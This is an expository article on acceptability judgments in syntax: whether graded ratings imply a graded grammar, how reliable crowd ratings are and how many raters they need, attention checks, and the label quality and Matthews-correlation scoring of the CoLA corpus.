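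A disagreement counts against the raters when their paraphrases show that they judged a different structure, or when their ratings change once a comma, a context or more time makes the intended structure clear. Hazout's and Phillips's pairs are good candidates for such misreading, but a plausible explanation alone doesn't show that raters misread them. Even if misreading explains the reversals, speakers still dislike "There is likely to appear a man", and a label that simply calls it acceptable would mislead.

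Two dialects are a reasonable explanation for an even split in a forced-choice task only if each speaker chooses consistently, because indifferent speakers picking at random can produce the same split. Researchers can tell these cases apart by giving each person several versions of the sentence pair. Indifferent speakers will switch between the two structures, while each speaker of either dialect will keep choosing the same one. If there are two dialects, the expert's label and the crowd's average are both incomplete, and the sentence needs a label for each group of speakers.

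## Do graded ratings show that grammar itself is graded?

Average acceptability ratings fill the whole scale from terrible to perfect. When Sam Featherston lined up about 1,000 of them in 2005, they rose in nearly a straight line, and the averages for Juzek's thousand sentences later did the same. Nobody in the debate disputes this. But most theories of syntax are binary, meaning that a grammar either generates a sentence or doesn't, and linguists disagree about whether middling averages count against such theories. They explain the averages in three ways:

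- The grammar is graded. It gives sentences degrees of well-formedness, and ratings reflect those degrees.
- The grammar is binary, but memory load, implausible meanings and other influences also affect ratings, and they move some sentences toward the middle.
- The grammar is binary, but speakers don't all have the same one. A sentence gets a middling average because some people's grammars generate it and other people's don't.

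More than one of these could be true, even of a single sentence.

### What an average hides

Suppose 20 people rate a sentence from 1 to 7. Very different sets of ratings can have the same average:

| Ratings | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| ten 1s and ten 7s | 4 | 3 |
| two 2s, four 3s, eight 4s, four 5s, two 6s | 4 | 1.1 |
| twenty 4s | 4 | 0 |

If twenty people rate a sentence, we would expect ten 1s and ten 7s from two groups with opposite grammars. Twenty 4s are hard to explain that way, since nobody clearly accepted or rejected the sentence. But they could come from either a graded grammar or a binary grammar that allows the sentence, if everyone finds it hard to read. Individual ratings can therefore count against a split population, but they can't by themselves show that grammar is graded.

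Featherston treats a group's average rating as the true value of a sentence, with the noise removed. In *Data and grammar*, den Dikken, Bernstein and colleagues (2007) reply that some of this "noise" is real differences between people's grammars. They take a grammar to be something in one person's head. Because languages change, they argue, members of a community must have slightly different grammars, and an experimenter can't know in advance which raters share one. In their view, averaging over all the raters mixes these grammars together and can make grammar look graded.

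Their example is a claim by the linguist Grewendorf about German pronouns. He reported that the reflexive *sich* sounds better than an ordinary pronoun when it refers back to an accusative object, and that the preference reverses with a dative object. Featherston's averages didn't show this pattern. But their error bars were long and overlapped, so den Dikken and colleagues suggest that some raters may have had exactly the judgments Grewendorf described.

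The averages can't rule that out. But these error bars show how uncertain each average is, which depends on the number of raters as well as on how much they differ. Long bars are a reason to look for a subgroup, and finding one would require individual raters' answers.

### What individual raters do

Lau, Clark and Lappin (2016), in *Grammaticality, Acceptability, and Probability*, looked at such answers. They first needed sentences with many kinds and degrees of fault, and they didn't want to choose the faults themselves. So they took sentences of 8 to 25 words from the British National Corpus, a large collection of British texts, and had Google Translate turn them into Norwegian, Spanish, Chinese or Japanese and back into English. With the originals, this gave them 2,500 sentences. These are the endings of five versions of one sentence, with the average rating of the whole sentence on a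 scale from 1 to 4:

| Translated through | Ending | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| (original) | their firepower was deadly | 3.69 |
| Spanish | their firepower was mortal | 3.00 |
| Norwegian | their firepower fatal | 2.40 |
| Chinese | their firepower is fatal | 1.79 |
| Japanese | firepower they were fatal | 1.18 |

Workers on Mechanical Turk judged how natural the sentences were. Some chose between "natural" and "unnatural", some picked from four options, and some moved a slider between "extremely unnatural" and "extremely natural". The slider took longer, so Lau and colleagues used it for only 250 of the sentences.

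Raters often chose positions between the two ends of the slider. If each rater had a binary grammar and directly reported whether it allowed the sentence, the ratings should cluster at the ends. Juzek and Häussler (2019), in *Semantic Influences on Syntactic Acceptability Ratings*, likewise report that most participants in their earlier work gave in-between ratings. Linzen and Oseki's Hebrew and Japanese speakers also showed no sign of splitting into two opposed groups. A split between raters who accept a sentence and raters who reject it is therefore a poor general explanation of middling averages, though it may be right for particular sentences, such as the one about a cat and a dog in the yard that divided Juzek and Häussler's raters.

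Lau and colleagues' chart of the slider ratings combines all the raters and all the sentences, so it shows that people often use the middle of the scale, but not whether they use it for the same sentences. Raters could still have disagreed about a sentence with a middling average. The publicly archived ratings from Lappin (2017), *The probabilistic representation of linguistic knowledge*, can't settle this, because they are averages.

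Averages can also mislead because they can be graded even when every answer is binary. In the yes/no task, each person could only call a sentence natural or unnatural, yet the average answers correlated at 0.92 with those from the four-option task and at 0.93 with those from the slider.

Bader and Häussler (2009), in *Toward a model of grammaticality judgments*, found a similarly close match, with a high correlation between the same people's judgments of the same sentences by magnitude estimation and by quick yes/no decisions. A questionnaire without time pressure gave much the same results. Bader and Häussler explain this with signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to describe how people decide whether they have noticed a faint signal. In such a model, a sentence produces an inner impression that varies a little from one reading to the next, and the speaker says "grammatical"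 whenever the impression is above a cut-off.

Suppose the impression varies with a standard deviation of 1. A sentence whose average impression is exactly at the cut-off then gets a "yes" half the time. If the average is 0.5 above the cut-off, the sentence gets a "yes" 69 percent of the time, and if it is 1.5 above, 93 percent. Twenty people with identical grammars could therefore split evenly over a sentence in a yes/no task. The model explains how graded impressions become binary answers, but not whether the impressions are graded because of the grammar or because of something else.

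### Is 4 more even than 106?

People also give graded ratings to categories that have no degrees. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, found that people rate some even numbers as better examples of an even number than others, although all numbers divisible by two are equally even. Graded ratings alone therefore don't show that a category is graded.

Lau and colleagues tested whether people choose the middle of a rating scale merely because it is there. They asked people to place 21 numbers on a slider from "definitely odd" to "definitely even". They also had people rate 50 drawings of bodies from very thin to very fat, since body weight does vary by degree. People hardly ever used the middle of the slider for numbers, so having a middle option isn't enough to make them choose it. They often used the middle for bodies, and the sentence ratings looked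 much more like the body ratings than the number ratings.

The comparison is good evidence that acceptability is graded for individual speakers. It is weaker evidence that grammar is graded, because anyone can check whether a number is even by looking at its last digit. A fairer comparison would use a binary property that is hard to judge, such as whether 1,027 is prime. Most people answering at a glance would probably put the slider near the middle, even though 1,027 is not prime (it is 13 times 79). If speakers have no direct access to their grammar, judging a sentence may be more like judging whether a number is prime than whether it is even.

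The questions about numbers and sentences were also worded differently. "Definitely odd" refers to a number's category, while "extremely natural" refers to a degree of naturalness. Armstrong and colleagues got graded answers about numbers when they asked how good an example each one was, so the wording may explain part of the difference between the number and sentence ratings.

Lau and colleagues accept that graded acceptability doesn't prove that grammar is graded. They quote Schütze, who wrote in 2011 that graded judgments are "perfectly compatible with a categorical model of grammar".

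### Can other influences fill the middle?

If grammar is binary, something else must explain why some sentences get intermediate ratings. Implausible meaning is one candidate. Juzek and Häussler had 37 British speakers rate sentences such as "My sister Jane is married to a lawyer", along with versions that replaced "lawyer" with "bachelor", "is" with "are", or both. Although the instructions told participants to ignore meaning and gave examples of how to do so, nonsensical meanings lowered the average rating of grammatical sentences from 5.85 to 4.58.

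That can explain why some good sentences get middling ratings, but most of the sentences in the middle are supposed to be bad. In Juzek and Häussler's earlier experiment with 100 journal examples, 43 had averages between 3 and 5, and about 33 of those were starred, which is two-thirds of all the starred sentences in the sample. If grammar is binary, something else must raise their ratings, and the experiment found no sign that a sensible meaning does so. Raters may also spread their answers to use the whole scale, but Juzek and Häussler think this explains only part of the pattern.

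Attention may be a better explanation for graded ratings. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, reviews experiments in which people read a short text before rating a sentence. The text raised low ratings and lowered high ones, even when it had nothing to do with the sentence. The researchers attribute this to people having less attention left for the form of the sentence while they are still processing the text. Reading an unrelated text presumably doesn't change anyone's grammar, so influences outside grammar can move the ratings of both good and bad sentences toward the middle. But most rating studies present sentences without a text, so the effect of reading one can't explain their results.

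Lau and colleagues instead tried to remove the influence of odd meanings. Five trained annotators marked which sentences from Adger's textbook had odd meanings, and the researchers kept 133 that did not. Crowd ratings of these sentences still covered the whole scale. The annotators agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.30 before the researchers discarded unreliable labels, so some odd sentences may have remained. Still, the result makes it unlikely that odd meanings explain most of the gradience.

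Bad sentences may also differ in how easily a reader can repair them. "The keys is on the table" has an obvious correction, while a scrambled sentence may have none. Both could be ungrammatical under a binary grammar, and readers could still rate the scrambled one lower. To test this, an experimenter could ask one group to correct the sentences and see whether their speed and their agreement on the corrections predict another group's ratings.

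### What would a graded grammar look like?

Chomsky himself proposed that sentences have "degrees of grammaticalness." In his 1965 version, words place broad and narrow requirements on their neighbours, and breaking a broader one makes a sentence worse. For instance, putting an adjective where a verb needs a noun is worse than using the wrong kind of noun. In 1986 he suggested that a sentence gets worse the more structural barriers a question word crosses as it moves to the front. Neither idea grew into a general account of degrees.

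Frank Keller and Featherston later developed graded grammars from experimental data. Keller (2003), in *A Psychophysical Law for Linguistic Judgments*, builds on the idea that acceptability can be measured with the techniques used for brightness and loudness. In his grammar, each constraint has a weight, and the costs of all violations add up:

$$\text{cost} = \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of constraint $i$ and $v_i$ is the number of times the sentence breaks it. Suppose a word-order constraint has a weight of 1 and an agreement constraint has a weight of 3. A sentence that breaks both has a total penalty of 4, and one that breaks the word-order constraint twice has a penalty of 2, so speakers should prefer the second sentence. Penalties also add up in Featherston's model, but it separates how good a sentence sounds from whether anyone would say it. Speakers normally produce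 the best of the available versions, so a sentence can be fairly acceptable and still almost never occur.

A grammar that assigns weights to violations makes testable predictions about how they combine. But correct predictions wouldn't prove that the weights belong to the grammar, since readers may also need more effort to repair two faults than one.

Lau and colleagues make the more radical proposal that a grammar assigns probabilities to sentences. They show that probability can't simply replace grammaticality. If a sentence counted as grammatical whenever its probability was above some threshold $\varepsilon$, there would be fewer than $1/\varepsilon$ grammatical sentences, because the probabilities of all sentences add up to 1. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, English would have fewer than 100. A lower threshold allows more, but never the unlimited number that a language contains. Probability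 also depends on a sentence's length and on how rare its words are, so Lau and colleagues use formulas that correct for both.

Lau and colleagues argue for a probabilistic grammar by comparing how well it and a binary grammar explain speakers' judgments. They hold that a theory of what speakers know should account for these judgments, which are graded. Language models with corrected probabilities predict the average ratings fairly well, whereas a binary grammar needs a theory of processing to explain why ratings vary by degree. Nobody had yet combined a binary grammar with such a theory in a form that predicts ratings for a wide range of sentences. Lau and colleagues conclude that the probabilistic account is the better explanation for now, but say explicitly that a binary grammar remains possible.

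Lau and colleagues are right to ask for a working alternative, since Schütze's demand for independent evidence applies to anyone who attributes awkward ratings to processing. But their models learn from ordinary text, which reflects what people find sensible and easy to say as well as what their grammar allows, and they acknowledge that the models don't separate syntax from meaning. A model could therefore predict ratings well by reproducing this mix of influences, even if none of the gradience came from grammar.

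Niu and Penn (2020), in *Grammaticality and Language Modelling*, add that a sentence's probability might summarize a group's judgments of it, just as the share of people who accept it does. A model could then match the group's averages even if each person's judgments were binary.

### The reply from syntacticians

In *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously*, Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues (2018) tested two of Lau and colleagues' model types on sentences that matter to syntacticians. One was a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. The other was a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running memory of the sentence. Both learned from the British National Corpus.

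The test sentences came from the 2013 journal sample, Adger's textbook and a new experiment that reordered the words of Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Crowd workers compared all 120 possible orders of the five words with one another, 7,140 pairs in all, with four judgments per pair. The researchers then scored the orders with the Elo system for ranking chess players, treating each comparison as a match. Three orders scored higher than Chomsky's own, including "Green colorless ideas sleep furiously".

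The researchers first measured how much of the variation in average ratings the models' scores explained. They then split the scores into two classes at the cut-off that best fitted the ratings, and compared these classes with the linguists' good and bad labels. Finally, they checked how often a model gave the higher score to the sentence that speakers liked less. For the journal and the textbook, they limited this last check to contrasts that earlier experiments had confirmed.

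| Measure | Journal | Textbook | Word orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation explained by models' scores | 13–15% | 27–31% | 10–20% |
| Variation explained by models' scores in two classes | 14–18% | 26–29% | not tested |
| Variation explained by linguists' labels | 61% | 75% | not tested |
| Pairs that models put in the wrong order | 23–24% | 12–15% | 12–35% |

Sprouse and colleagues describe this as a trade-off. The models explain some of the gradience, which a binary grammar alone can't, but they miss many contrasts that syntactic theories are meant to capture.

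In *Gradient Probabilistic Models vs Categorical Grammars*, Lappin and Lau object that the linguists' labels are "neither a grammar nor a model". The labels are human judgments, and using them to represent a binary grammar assumes that such a grammar produced them, which is the point in dispute. The objection is convincing, because the comparison shows only that linguists predict a crowd's ratings better than two simple language models do, which nobody had doubted. The test of pairs has a related problem, since it kept only journal and textbook contrasts on which linguists and crowds agreed, so the linguists' labels were guaranteed a perfect score.

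Sprouse and colleagues had already called the journal comparison "a bit circular" and presented the labels as an upper limit on what a binary grammar could achieve. They concede that no single formal grammar covers all the journal's examples, but think the textbook is a better case because Adger designed its analyses to fit together. But nobody had turned the textbook's theory into a program and tested whether it produces the book's labels.

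Lappin and Lau argue that the models did better than they seem to have, because no model should be expected to predict the crowd's ratings better than linguists do. They divide the neural network's correlation with the journal ratings, 0.40 in the two-class test, by the linguists' correlation, which they give as 0.71, and get 0.56. But Sprouse and colleagues report the linguists' correlation as 0.78, which would lower the result to 0.51. For the textbook ratings, the result is about 0.59 with either group's figures.

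The high figures for the labels also depend on which sentences linguists choose to publish. Lau and colleagues compare this to measuring only very tall and very short people, whom two labels would describe well even though height is continuous. Syntacticians usually look for clear contrasts, and the ratings in both the journal and textbook samples have two peaks.

The blog post *degrees of grammaticality* (2015) points out that everyone prefers Chomsky's sentence to a jumble of the same words, and that such judgments are consistent over a wide range of pairs. This agreement is weak evidence for a binary grammar, because people also agree about which of two friends is taller, and height is graded.

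The 2018 results can't show whether grammar is graded, because Lau and colleagues' models differ from traditional grammars in two ways. As Sprouse and colleagues recognize, the models give graded scores and also learn from strings of words without built-in rules or categories. The models' errors may come from their limited representation of sentence structure, which would not count against a graded grammar with rules, such as Keller's. To isolate the effect of gradience, researchers would need to compare two grammars with the same rules, only one of which weights violations, and combine each with the same theory of processing.

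Sprouse and colleagues agree that a complete theory of acceptability ratings would be valuable. They add that few fields of cognitive science have a complete theory of their own data, and that most rely on controlled comparisons instead. This is a reasonable defence of how syntacticians work, because comparing two closely matched sentences can reveal a constraint without explaining either sentence's exact rating. But such a comparison can't show whether breaking the constraint makes a sentence ungrammatical or only less grammatical.

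In his 2026 review, Lappin again treats acceptability as graded, but in a footnote he leaves open whether grammaticality is binary. The evidence also leaves that question largely open. But individual speakers judge sentences by degree, so a good or bad label omits part of what they report, whether their grammar is binary or graded.

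## How reliable are graded ratings, and how many raters are needed?

An average rating is more informative than a linguist's star only if it is reliable, meaning that other raters, or the same raters on another occasion, would give the sentence a similar score. Reliable ratings can still be wrong, like a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high. But readers can conclude little from unreliable ratings, and can't use them to decide whether a linguist's label was wrong.

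### How averaging removes noise

The simplest check is **split-half reliability**, which needs only one experiment. A researcher randomly splits the raters into two halves, averages each half's ratings of each sentence, and correlates the two sets of averages. A correlation near 1 means that the two halves gave the sentences nearly the same relative ratings.

This value is too low for the whole group, because each half has only half of the raters. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for that. If one rater's reliability is $r$, the average of $k$ raters has the reliability

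$$r_k = \frac{k r}{1 + (k-1) r}$$

Suppose two people's ratings of the same sentences correlate at $r = 0.3$. Then 30 percent of the variation in one person's ratings comes from judgments that raters share, and 70 percent comes from slips, moods and personal taste. Averaging the ratings of ten people keeps the shared part at 30 and reduces the rest from 70 to 7. The shared part is then 30/37, or 0.81, of the variation in the average ratings.

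| Raters | Reliability of their average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.81 |
| 30 | 0.93 |

If a researcher splits 20 such raters into two groups of ten, the groups' averages should correlate at about 0.81. Putting 0.81 into the formula with $k = 2$ gives 0.90 for all 20.

The formula assumes that raters make independent errors. An error that most raters share, as with the sentence about the rat, the cat and the dog, raises the estimated reliability.

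Reliability also depends on which sentences people rate. When a set runs from word salad to perfect English, the differences are large and easy to reproduce. If the sentences are all of similar quality, with a tenth as much real variation and the same noise, the reliability of ten raters falls from 0.81 to 0.30. A high correlation over a mixed set therefore doesn't show that the ratings can separate two sentences of similar quality.

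### The same sentences twice

Langsford, Perfors and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying sentence acceptability measures*, ran the fullest test of whether ratings repeat. They took one version of each of the 150 pairs in the 2013 journal sample, 300 sentences in all, and had people on Mechanical Turk judge them in four tasks:

- Likert ratings, using five buttons between "Bad" and "Good"
- magnitude estimation, with a reference sentence worth 100
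- forced choice between the two sentences of a published pair
- forced choice between two sentences drawn at random from the 300

Both choice tasks also let people answer that the sentences were equally acceptable.

Each participant did one rating task and one choice task, with 40 judgments in each. They then spent a few minutes looking for differences between flickering photographs, to make them forget their answers, and judged everything again in a new order. A second group judged the sentences only once. Comparing each participant's two rounds shows how much one person's judgments change. Comparing the two groups also captures differences between people, along with some noise from drawing new sets of sentences.

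Langsford and colleagues found high correlations for every task. People agreed with themselves slightly more than with other people, but for Likert ratings the difference was not significant. With about 18 ratings per sentence, the averages from two different groups of Likert raters correlated at roughly 0.95. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a single rating's reliability is therefore about 0.5, higher than the 0.3 in the example above.

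Reliability came close to its maximum with about 100 participants, or 13 ratings per sentence, which is where the formula predicts that gains should become small. If a single rating has a reliability of 0.5, the average of 13 ratings has a reliability of about 0.93, and increasing the number to 30 raises it only to 0.97.

The test of individuals is a little lenient because both rounds took place in one sitting, so some people may have remembered their answers despite the photographs. It also did not show whether they would have given the same answers a month later.

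### What each task adds

Langsford and colleagues also asked whether repeating the measurement would change the result for each of the 150 published pairs. The result could be a significant difference in either direction or no significant difference. The table shows numbers of pairs, and its first column of numbers uses only the first round.

| Measure | No significant difference | Verdict changed, same people | Verdict changed, new people |
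|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice, published pairs | 11 | 13 | 15 |
| Likert, z-scored | 24 | 11 | 17 |
| Random pairs, converted to a scale | 31 | 12 | 18 |
| Magnitude estimation, z-scored | 35 | 15 | 21 |
| Magnitude estimation, not z-scored | 44 | 18 | 28 |
| Random pairs, share of wins | 49 | 26 | 27 |

With new Likert raters, about one pair in nine got a different verdict. All of these changes were between a significant difference and no significant difference, and no pair reversed direction. An experiment with about 20 ratings per sentence can therefore give a good estimate of the convergence rate, the share of published contrasts that hold up, without reliably identifying which contrasts fail. The differences between tasks in the first column are too large to be due to chance, but those in the two right-hand columns could be.

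Magnitude estimation again failed to give finer measurements, as it had in Weskott and Fanselow's 2011 comparison on German sentences. Bard, Robertson and Sorace recommended it to linguists in 1996 because it lets people make distinctions as fine as they like, and they had evidence that people can tell apart more than five levels of acceptability. Yet a five-point scale detected more differences, partly because an average can fall between the points. If half the raters choose 3 and half choose 4, the sentence gets 3.5.

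Magnitude estimation lets people choose any number, so each person can invent their own scale. In data from Langsford and colleagues, magnitude estimates were much more consistent when the same people repeated the task than when different people did it. Z-scoring closed much of this gap, but magnitude estimation still did worse than Likert ratings, even though the participants had practised estimating the lengths of lines until they were close to correct.

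Sprouse's 2011 test of whether people can judge ratios of acceptability suggests why the practice with lines doesn't carry over. Someone who can judge ratios should reach the same level of acceptability whether they first find a sentence twice as good as the reference and then one 1.5 times as good as that, or take the two steps in the opposite order. People broadly pass this test with brightness, but most of Sprouse's participants failed it with sentences.

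Forced choice was the most sensitive task, but for 14 of the 150 pairs it significantly favored the sentence that the linguist had marked as worse. No other measure did this for more than two pairs. Most of the 14 results probably reflect real preferences too small for the other tasks to detect. Others may come from showing the sentences side by side. One pair was "There are leaves burnt" and "There are leaves green", where the linguist's analysis predicts that the first is better. People chose the second, perhaps because "green" goes so naturally with "leaves", but "burnt" did better in the tasks that didn't present the two together. Forced choice was also the only task that, with small samples, sometimes gave a significant result that reversed when more people answered.

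The solution is to write several versions of each pair with different words, since few other words are as closely associated as "green" and "leaves". Langsford and colleagues deliberately used only one version, so their 14 reversals provide little evidence about the linguists' general claims and mainly illustrate the risk of relying on one pair of sentences.

When raters choose between random pairs of sentences, raw scores are unreliable because a sentence is chosen more often if it happens to be paired with worse ones. A Thurstone model corrects for this by placing all the sentences on one scale, where the distance between two sentences accounts for how often people choose one over the other. In a simple version, people choose the better sentence 84 percent of the time when the two are one unit apart, and 98 percent of the time when they are two units apart.

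Thurstone scores calculated from people's choices between two sentences correlated at 0.95 with the average Likert ratings from a different group. Because these choices don't involve a rating scale, the correlation is good evidence that the five-point scale doesn't create the graded pattern in the averages. The gradience could still come from disagreement between people, since Thurstone scaling, like averaging, can turn disagreement into intermediate scores.

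Ratings from any of these tasks can be reliable and still measure a mixture of things. French speakers can ask when someone will arrive by saying "Quand arriveras-tu ?", which schoolbooks recommend, or "Tu arriveras quand ?", which is far more common in recorded conversation. In *Good French isn’t always best. Acceptability and linguistic prescriptivism*, Thiberge and Hemforth (2025) found that speakers distinguish correct French from suitable everyday French when they get a separate scale for each. They can't express that difference on a single acceptability scale, and adding raters wouldn't change this.

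### Are seven speakers enough?

Mahowald and colleagues used their replication of journal judgments to design a test cheap enough for routine use. The researcher writes seven versions of a contrast, shows each to a different person who doesn't know the prediction, and asks which sentence is better. If all seven choose the predicted sentence, participants in a full experiment would probably choose it at least 75 percent of the time, with a best estimate of 93 percent. The test would have cost less than 50 cents on Mechanical Turk.

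Seven answers can support such a strong conclusion because the rule adds information about earlier contrasts. In the replication, preferences were usually lopsided, with few near 50 percent. Mahowald and colleagues describe this pattern with a curve that is high at both ends and low in the middle. In the calculation, it works like 0.6 of a vote for each sentence before anyone has answered. After seven votes for the predicted sentence, the estimated preference is

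$$\frac{7 + 0.6}{7 + 0.6 + 0.6} = 0.93$$

The curve is symmetrical, so it doesn't assume that the linguist is right. It assumes only that speakers tend to agree with one another.

| Unanimous speakers | Estimated preference | 95% likely to be at least |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 53% |
| 5 | 90% | 67% |
| 7 | 93% | 75% |
| 10 | 95% | 81% |

Without the information about earlier contrasts, it would take 12 unanimous speakers to get a lower limit of 75 percent.

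These figures come from the manuscript. In the published article, Mahowald and colleagues recommend at least five speakers but keep the figures of 75 and 93 percent. The manuscript's table supports only 67 and 90 percent for five speakers, so the two versions must use different calculations, and seven speakers is the safer choice.

The researchers tested the rule on their own data by repeatedly drawing seven answers for each of the 100 contrasts. On average, all seven answers agreed for 46 contrasts. In the full experiment, those contrasts had an average preference of 93 percent, and none was below 72 percent. Estimating the curve from half of the contrasts and testing it on the other half gave nearly the same result.

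The rule assumes that the new contrast resembles the ones in the journal, that the seven people answer independently, and that the researcher runs the test only once. If the true preference is 75 percent, seven people will all choose the predicted sentence about 13 percent of the time. A researcher who repeats the test up to five times has about an even chance of getting at least one unanimous result.

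A failed test is much less informative than a passed one. Even if 90 percent of answers favor a sentence, seven people will all prefer it less than half the time. For the test to have an 80 percent chance of confirming a contrast, about 97 percent of answers must favor the sentence. Mahowald and colleagues therefore recommend the test for contrasts that the researcher expects to be unanimous, and a larger experiment for the rest.

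Researchers planning those larger experiments need to know their statistical power, the chance of detecting a difference that exists. Sprouse and Almeida (2017), in *Design sensitivity and statistical power in acceptability judgment experiments*, estimated it for about 50 real contrasts. They had 144 people judge the contrasts in each of four tasks, then drew thousands of random samples of 5 to 100 people and counted how often the samples gave a significant result. With an ordinary significance test, forced choice reached 80 percent power, the usual target, with about 30 people for small differences, 16 for medium ones, 11 for large ones and 8 for very large ones. Likert ratings and magnitude estimation had less power, and yes/no answers usually had the least.

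The figure of eight people fits well with the seven-speaker rule, since both apply to very clear contrasts. But a significant result shows only that some difference exists, while seven unanimous answers suggest a large difference. Seven people are far too few for a subtle contrast by either standard.

Labelling single sentences is a different problem, because there may be no pair to compare. Buchanan, Elsherif and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy in parameter estimation and simulation approaches for sample-size planning*, suggest choosing a sample large enough to measure each item precisely, whatever test comes later. Suppose ratings of a sentence on a scale from 1 to 7 have a standard deviation of 1.5. The average then has a margin of error of about 0.54 points with 30 raters and 0.29 with 100. So 30 raters are enough to place a sentence that averages 6 above the midpoint of 4, but not one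 that averages 4.3.

### Are the raters paying attention?

Online experiments make large samples affordable, but the experimenter can't see who is answering. *Lecture 3*, a set of course slides on grammaticality judgments, describes how Sprouse compared 176 people in a laboratory with 176 on Mechanical Turk in 2011. The laboratory sessions took three months. The two groups gave almost the same judgments, though Sprouse rejected slightly more of the online participants.

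Careless raters do the most damage when the sample is small. Suppose 95 percent of attentive raters prefer one sentence to another, and a tenth of all raters choose at random. The share who choose the preferred sentence drops only to 90.5 percent, but the chance that seven raters all choose it drops from 70 to 50 percent.

Langsford and colleagues recruited 611 people and excluded 77. Sixty of these failed an attention check, ten weren't native speakers, four had taken part before, and three had browsers that didn't save their answers. The checks used sentences with an obvious answer, such as "Eva was killed by John" against "Eva was killed from John", and anyone who preferred the bad sentence was excluded.

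Experimenters can use separate check sentences to exclude careless raters without looking at their answers to the sentences under test. This is a better method than that of the replication by Mahowald and colleagues, which excluded people partly for disagreeing too often with the published judgments. But the check sentences must be very obvious, or speakers of another dialect will be excluded too.

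AI tools now threaten this safeguard. In 2025 Zhang, Xu and Alvero reported that about a third of the participants they surveyed on an online research platform had used AI to help answer open-ended questions. The share is probably lower for ratings, since clicking a button takes less effort than writing a paragraph. The same year, Sean Westwood built an AI agent that filled in surveys by itself and passed 99.8 percent of standard attention checks. A dishonest participant could use such an agent, but this result doesn't show how many do.

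Asking raters whether Eva was killed "by" or "from" John catches people who aren't reading, but any current language model would answer correctly. Ratings from such models could raise the measured reliability, because copies of one model tend to give similar ratings. If researchers used these ratings to evaluate language models, they would partly be comparing models with models. Repeating Sprouse's comparison today, with one group of raters in a supervised room, would show how far online ratings still reflect what speakers think.

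## What ceiling do the labels of CoLA set for a model's score?

Adding raters can make an average rating more reliable, but CoLA has only one label per sentence, so there are no other ratings to offset a mistake. A model that judges every sentence correctly is still marked wrong wherever the label is wrong. Wrong labels therefore set a **ceiling**, the highest score that a model with faultless judgment could be expected to get.

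### How Warstadt and colleagues built CoLA

Warstadt and colleagues took CoLA's 10,657 sentences from 23 linguistics publications. Over 40 percent of the sentences come from the three largest sources, which are a textbook by Kim and Sells, Beth Levin's reference book on English verbs, and John Robert Ross's 1967 dissertation on islands. About 70 percent of the corpus is labeled acceptable, but the share ranges from 57 percent in an article on relative clauses to 85 percent in one of the textbooks.

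Besides reducing the authors' marks to two labels, the compilers left out four kinds of bad sentence:

| What is wrong with it | Example |
|---|---|
| It describes an odd situation | Bill fell off the ladder in an hour. |
| It can't have the intended meaning | He loves John. (meaning "John loves himself") |
| It breaks a rule that people learn at school | Prepositions are good to end sentences with. |
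| It contains an impossible word | This train is arrivable. |

These exclusions probably raise the ceiling. For example, "He loves John" is acceptable if "he" and "John" are different people, and a model given only the words cannot determine which meaning the linguist intended.

The compilers also edited some sentences. They restricted the vocabulary to the 100,000 most frequent words in the British National Corpus, so "That new handle unscrews easily" became "That new handle detaches easily". They completed fragments, turning "The Bill's book" into "The Bill's book has a red cover". They made these changes by hand to keep each linguist's point, but the linguists had not judged the new sentences. An edited sentence can therefore have a wrong label even if the linguist was right about the original.

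Warstadt and colleagues give two reasons for using only two labels. One is that the dominant theories predict only whether a sentence is grammatical, which explains why a syntactician would want such labels. The other is that linguists usually design their published examples to be clearly good or clearly bad, but the many middling average ratings in Juzek's dataset count against this.

### Five linguists check 200 labels

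Warstadt and colleagues tested the reliability of the labels by having five linguistics PhD students, all native speakers of English, judge 200 of the sentences as acceptable or unacceptable. The students agreed with 86.1 percent of the labels on average. Their majority vote agreed with 87 percent, so it contradicted 26 of the 200 labels.

If every label were correct and each student independently made a mistake on 14 percent of the sentences, at least three of the five would be right about 98 percent of the time. The majority vote matched CoLA's labels on only 87 percent of the sentences, which means the students tended to disagree with CoLA about the same sentences.

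The students also agreed with their own majority 93 percent of the time. This figure slightly overstates their agreement because each student's vote counts toward the majority. Five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69 percent of the time. Still, the students clearly agreed more with one another than with the labels.

Warstadt and colleagues trace one or two of the 13 points to faulty character recognition, since software that turns scanned pages into text can garble a sentence or lose its star. They attribute the rest to missing context and to dialect differences between the students and the original authors. Some authors may also have misjudged their examples, and some may have used a star only to mean "worse than the sentence above".

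The estimate that 13 percent of the labels contradict the majority comes from 200 sentences, so it has a margin of error of about five points either way. The article's text also conflicts with its table of results. The text gives 87 percent for the majority vote, but the table gives 87 percent for one half of the sentences and 91 percent for the other, which averages to 89. *Linguistic Analysis of Pretrained Sentence Encoders with Acceptability Judgments* (Warstadt and Bowman, 2019) also reports a better result for the vote in this test than the original text does. Perhaps the text quotes the figure for one half by mistake, in which case 11 percent of the labels contradict the majority. The students' answers are public, so anyone could check this quickly.

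### The Matthews correlation

Accuracy rewards a model for calling every sentence acceptable, so Warstadt and colleagues also report the **Matthews correlation** (MCC), the correlation between two sets of binary labels. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for unrelated labels. It is calculated from four counts: good sentences that the model accepts ($TP$), bad ones that it rejects ($TN$), bad ones that it accepts ($FP$) and good ones that it rejects ($FN$).

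$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

Suppose 140 of 200 sentences have the label "good" and 60 have the label "bad". A model accepts 128 of the good ones and rejects 46 of the bad ones, so it gets 12 good and 14 bad sentences wrong. Its accuracy is 174 out of 200, or 87 percent, and its MCC is

$$\frac{128 \cdot 46 - 14 \cdot 12}{\sqrt{142 \cdot 140 \cdot 60 \cdot 58}} = \frac{5720}{8318} = 0.69$$

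The program that accepts every sentence has no true or false rejections, so the numerator of its MCC is 0, and the MCC is 0 by convention.

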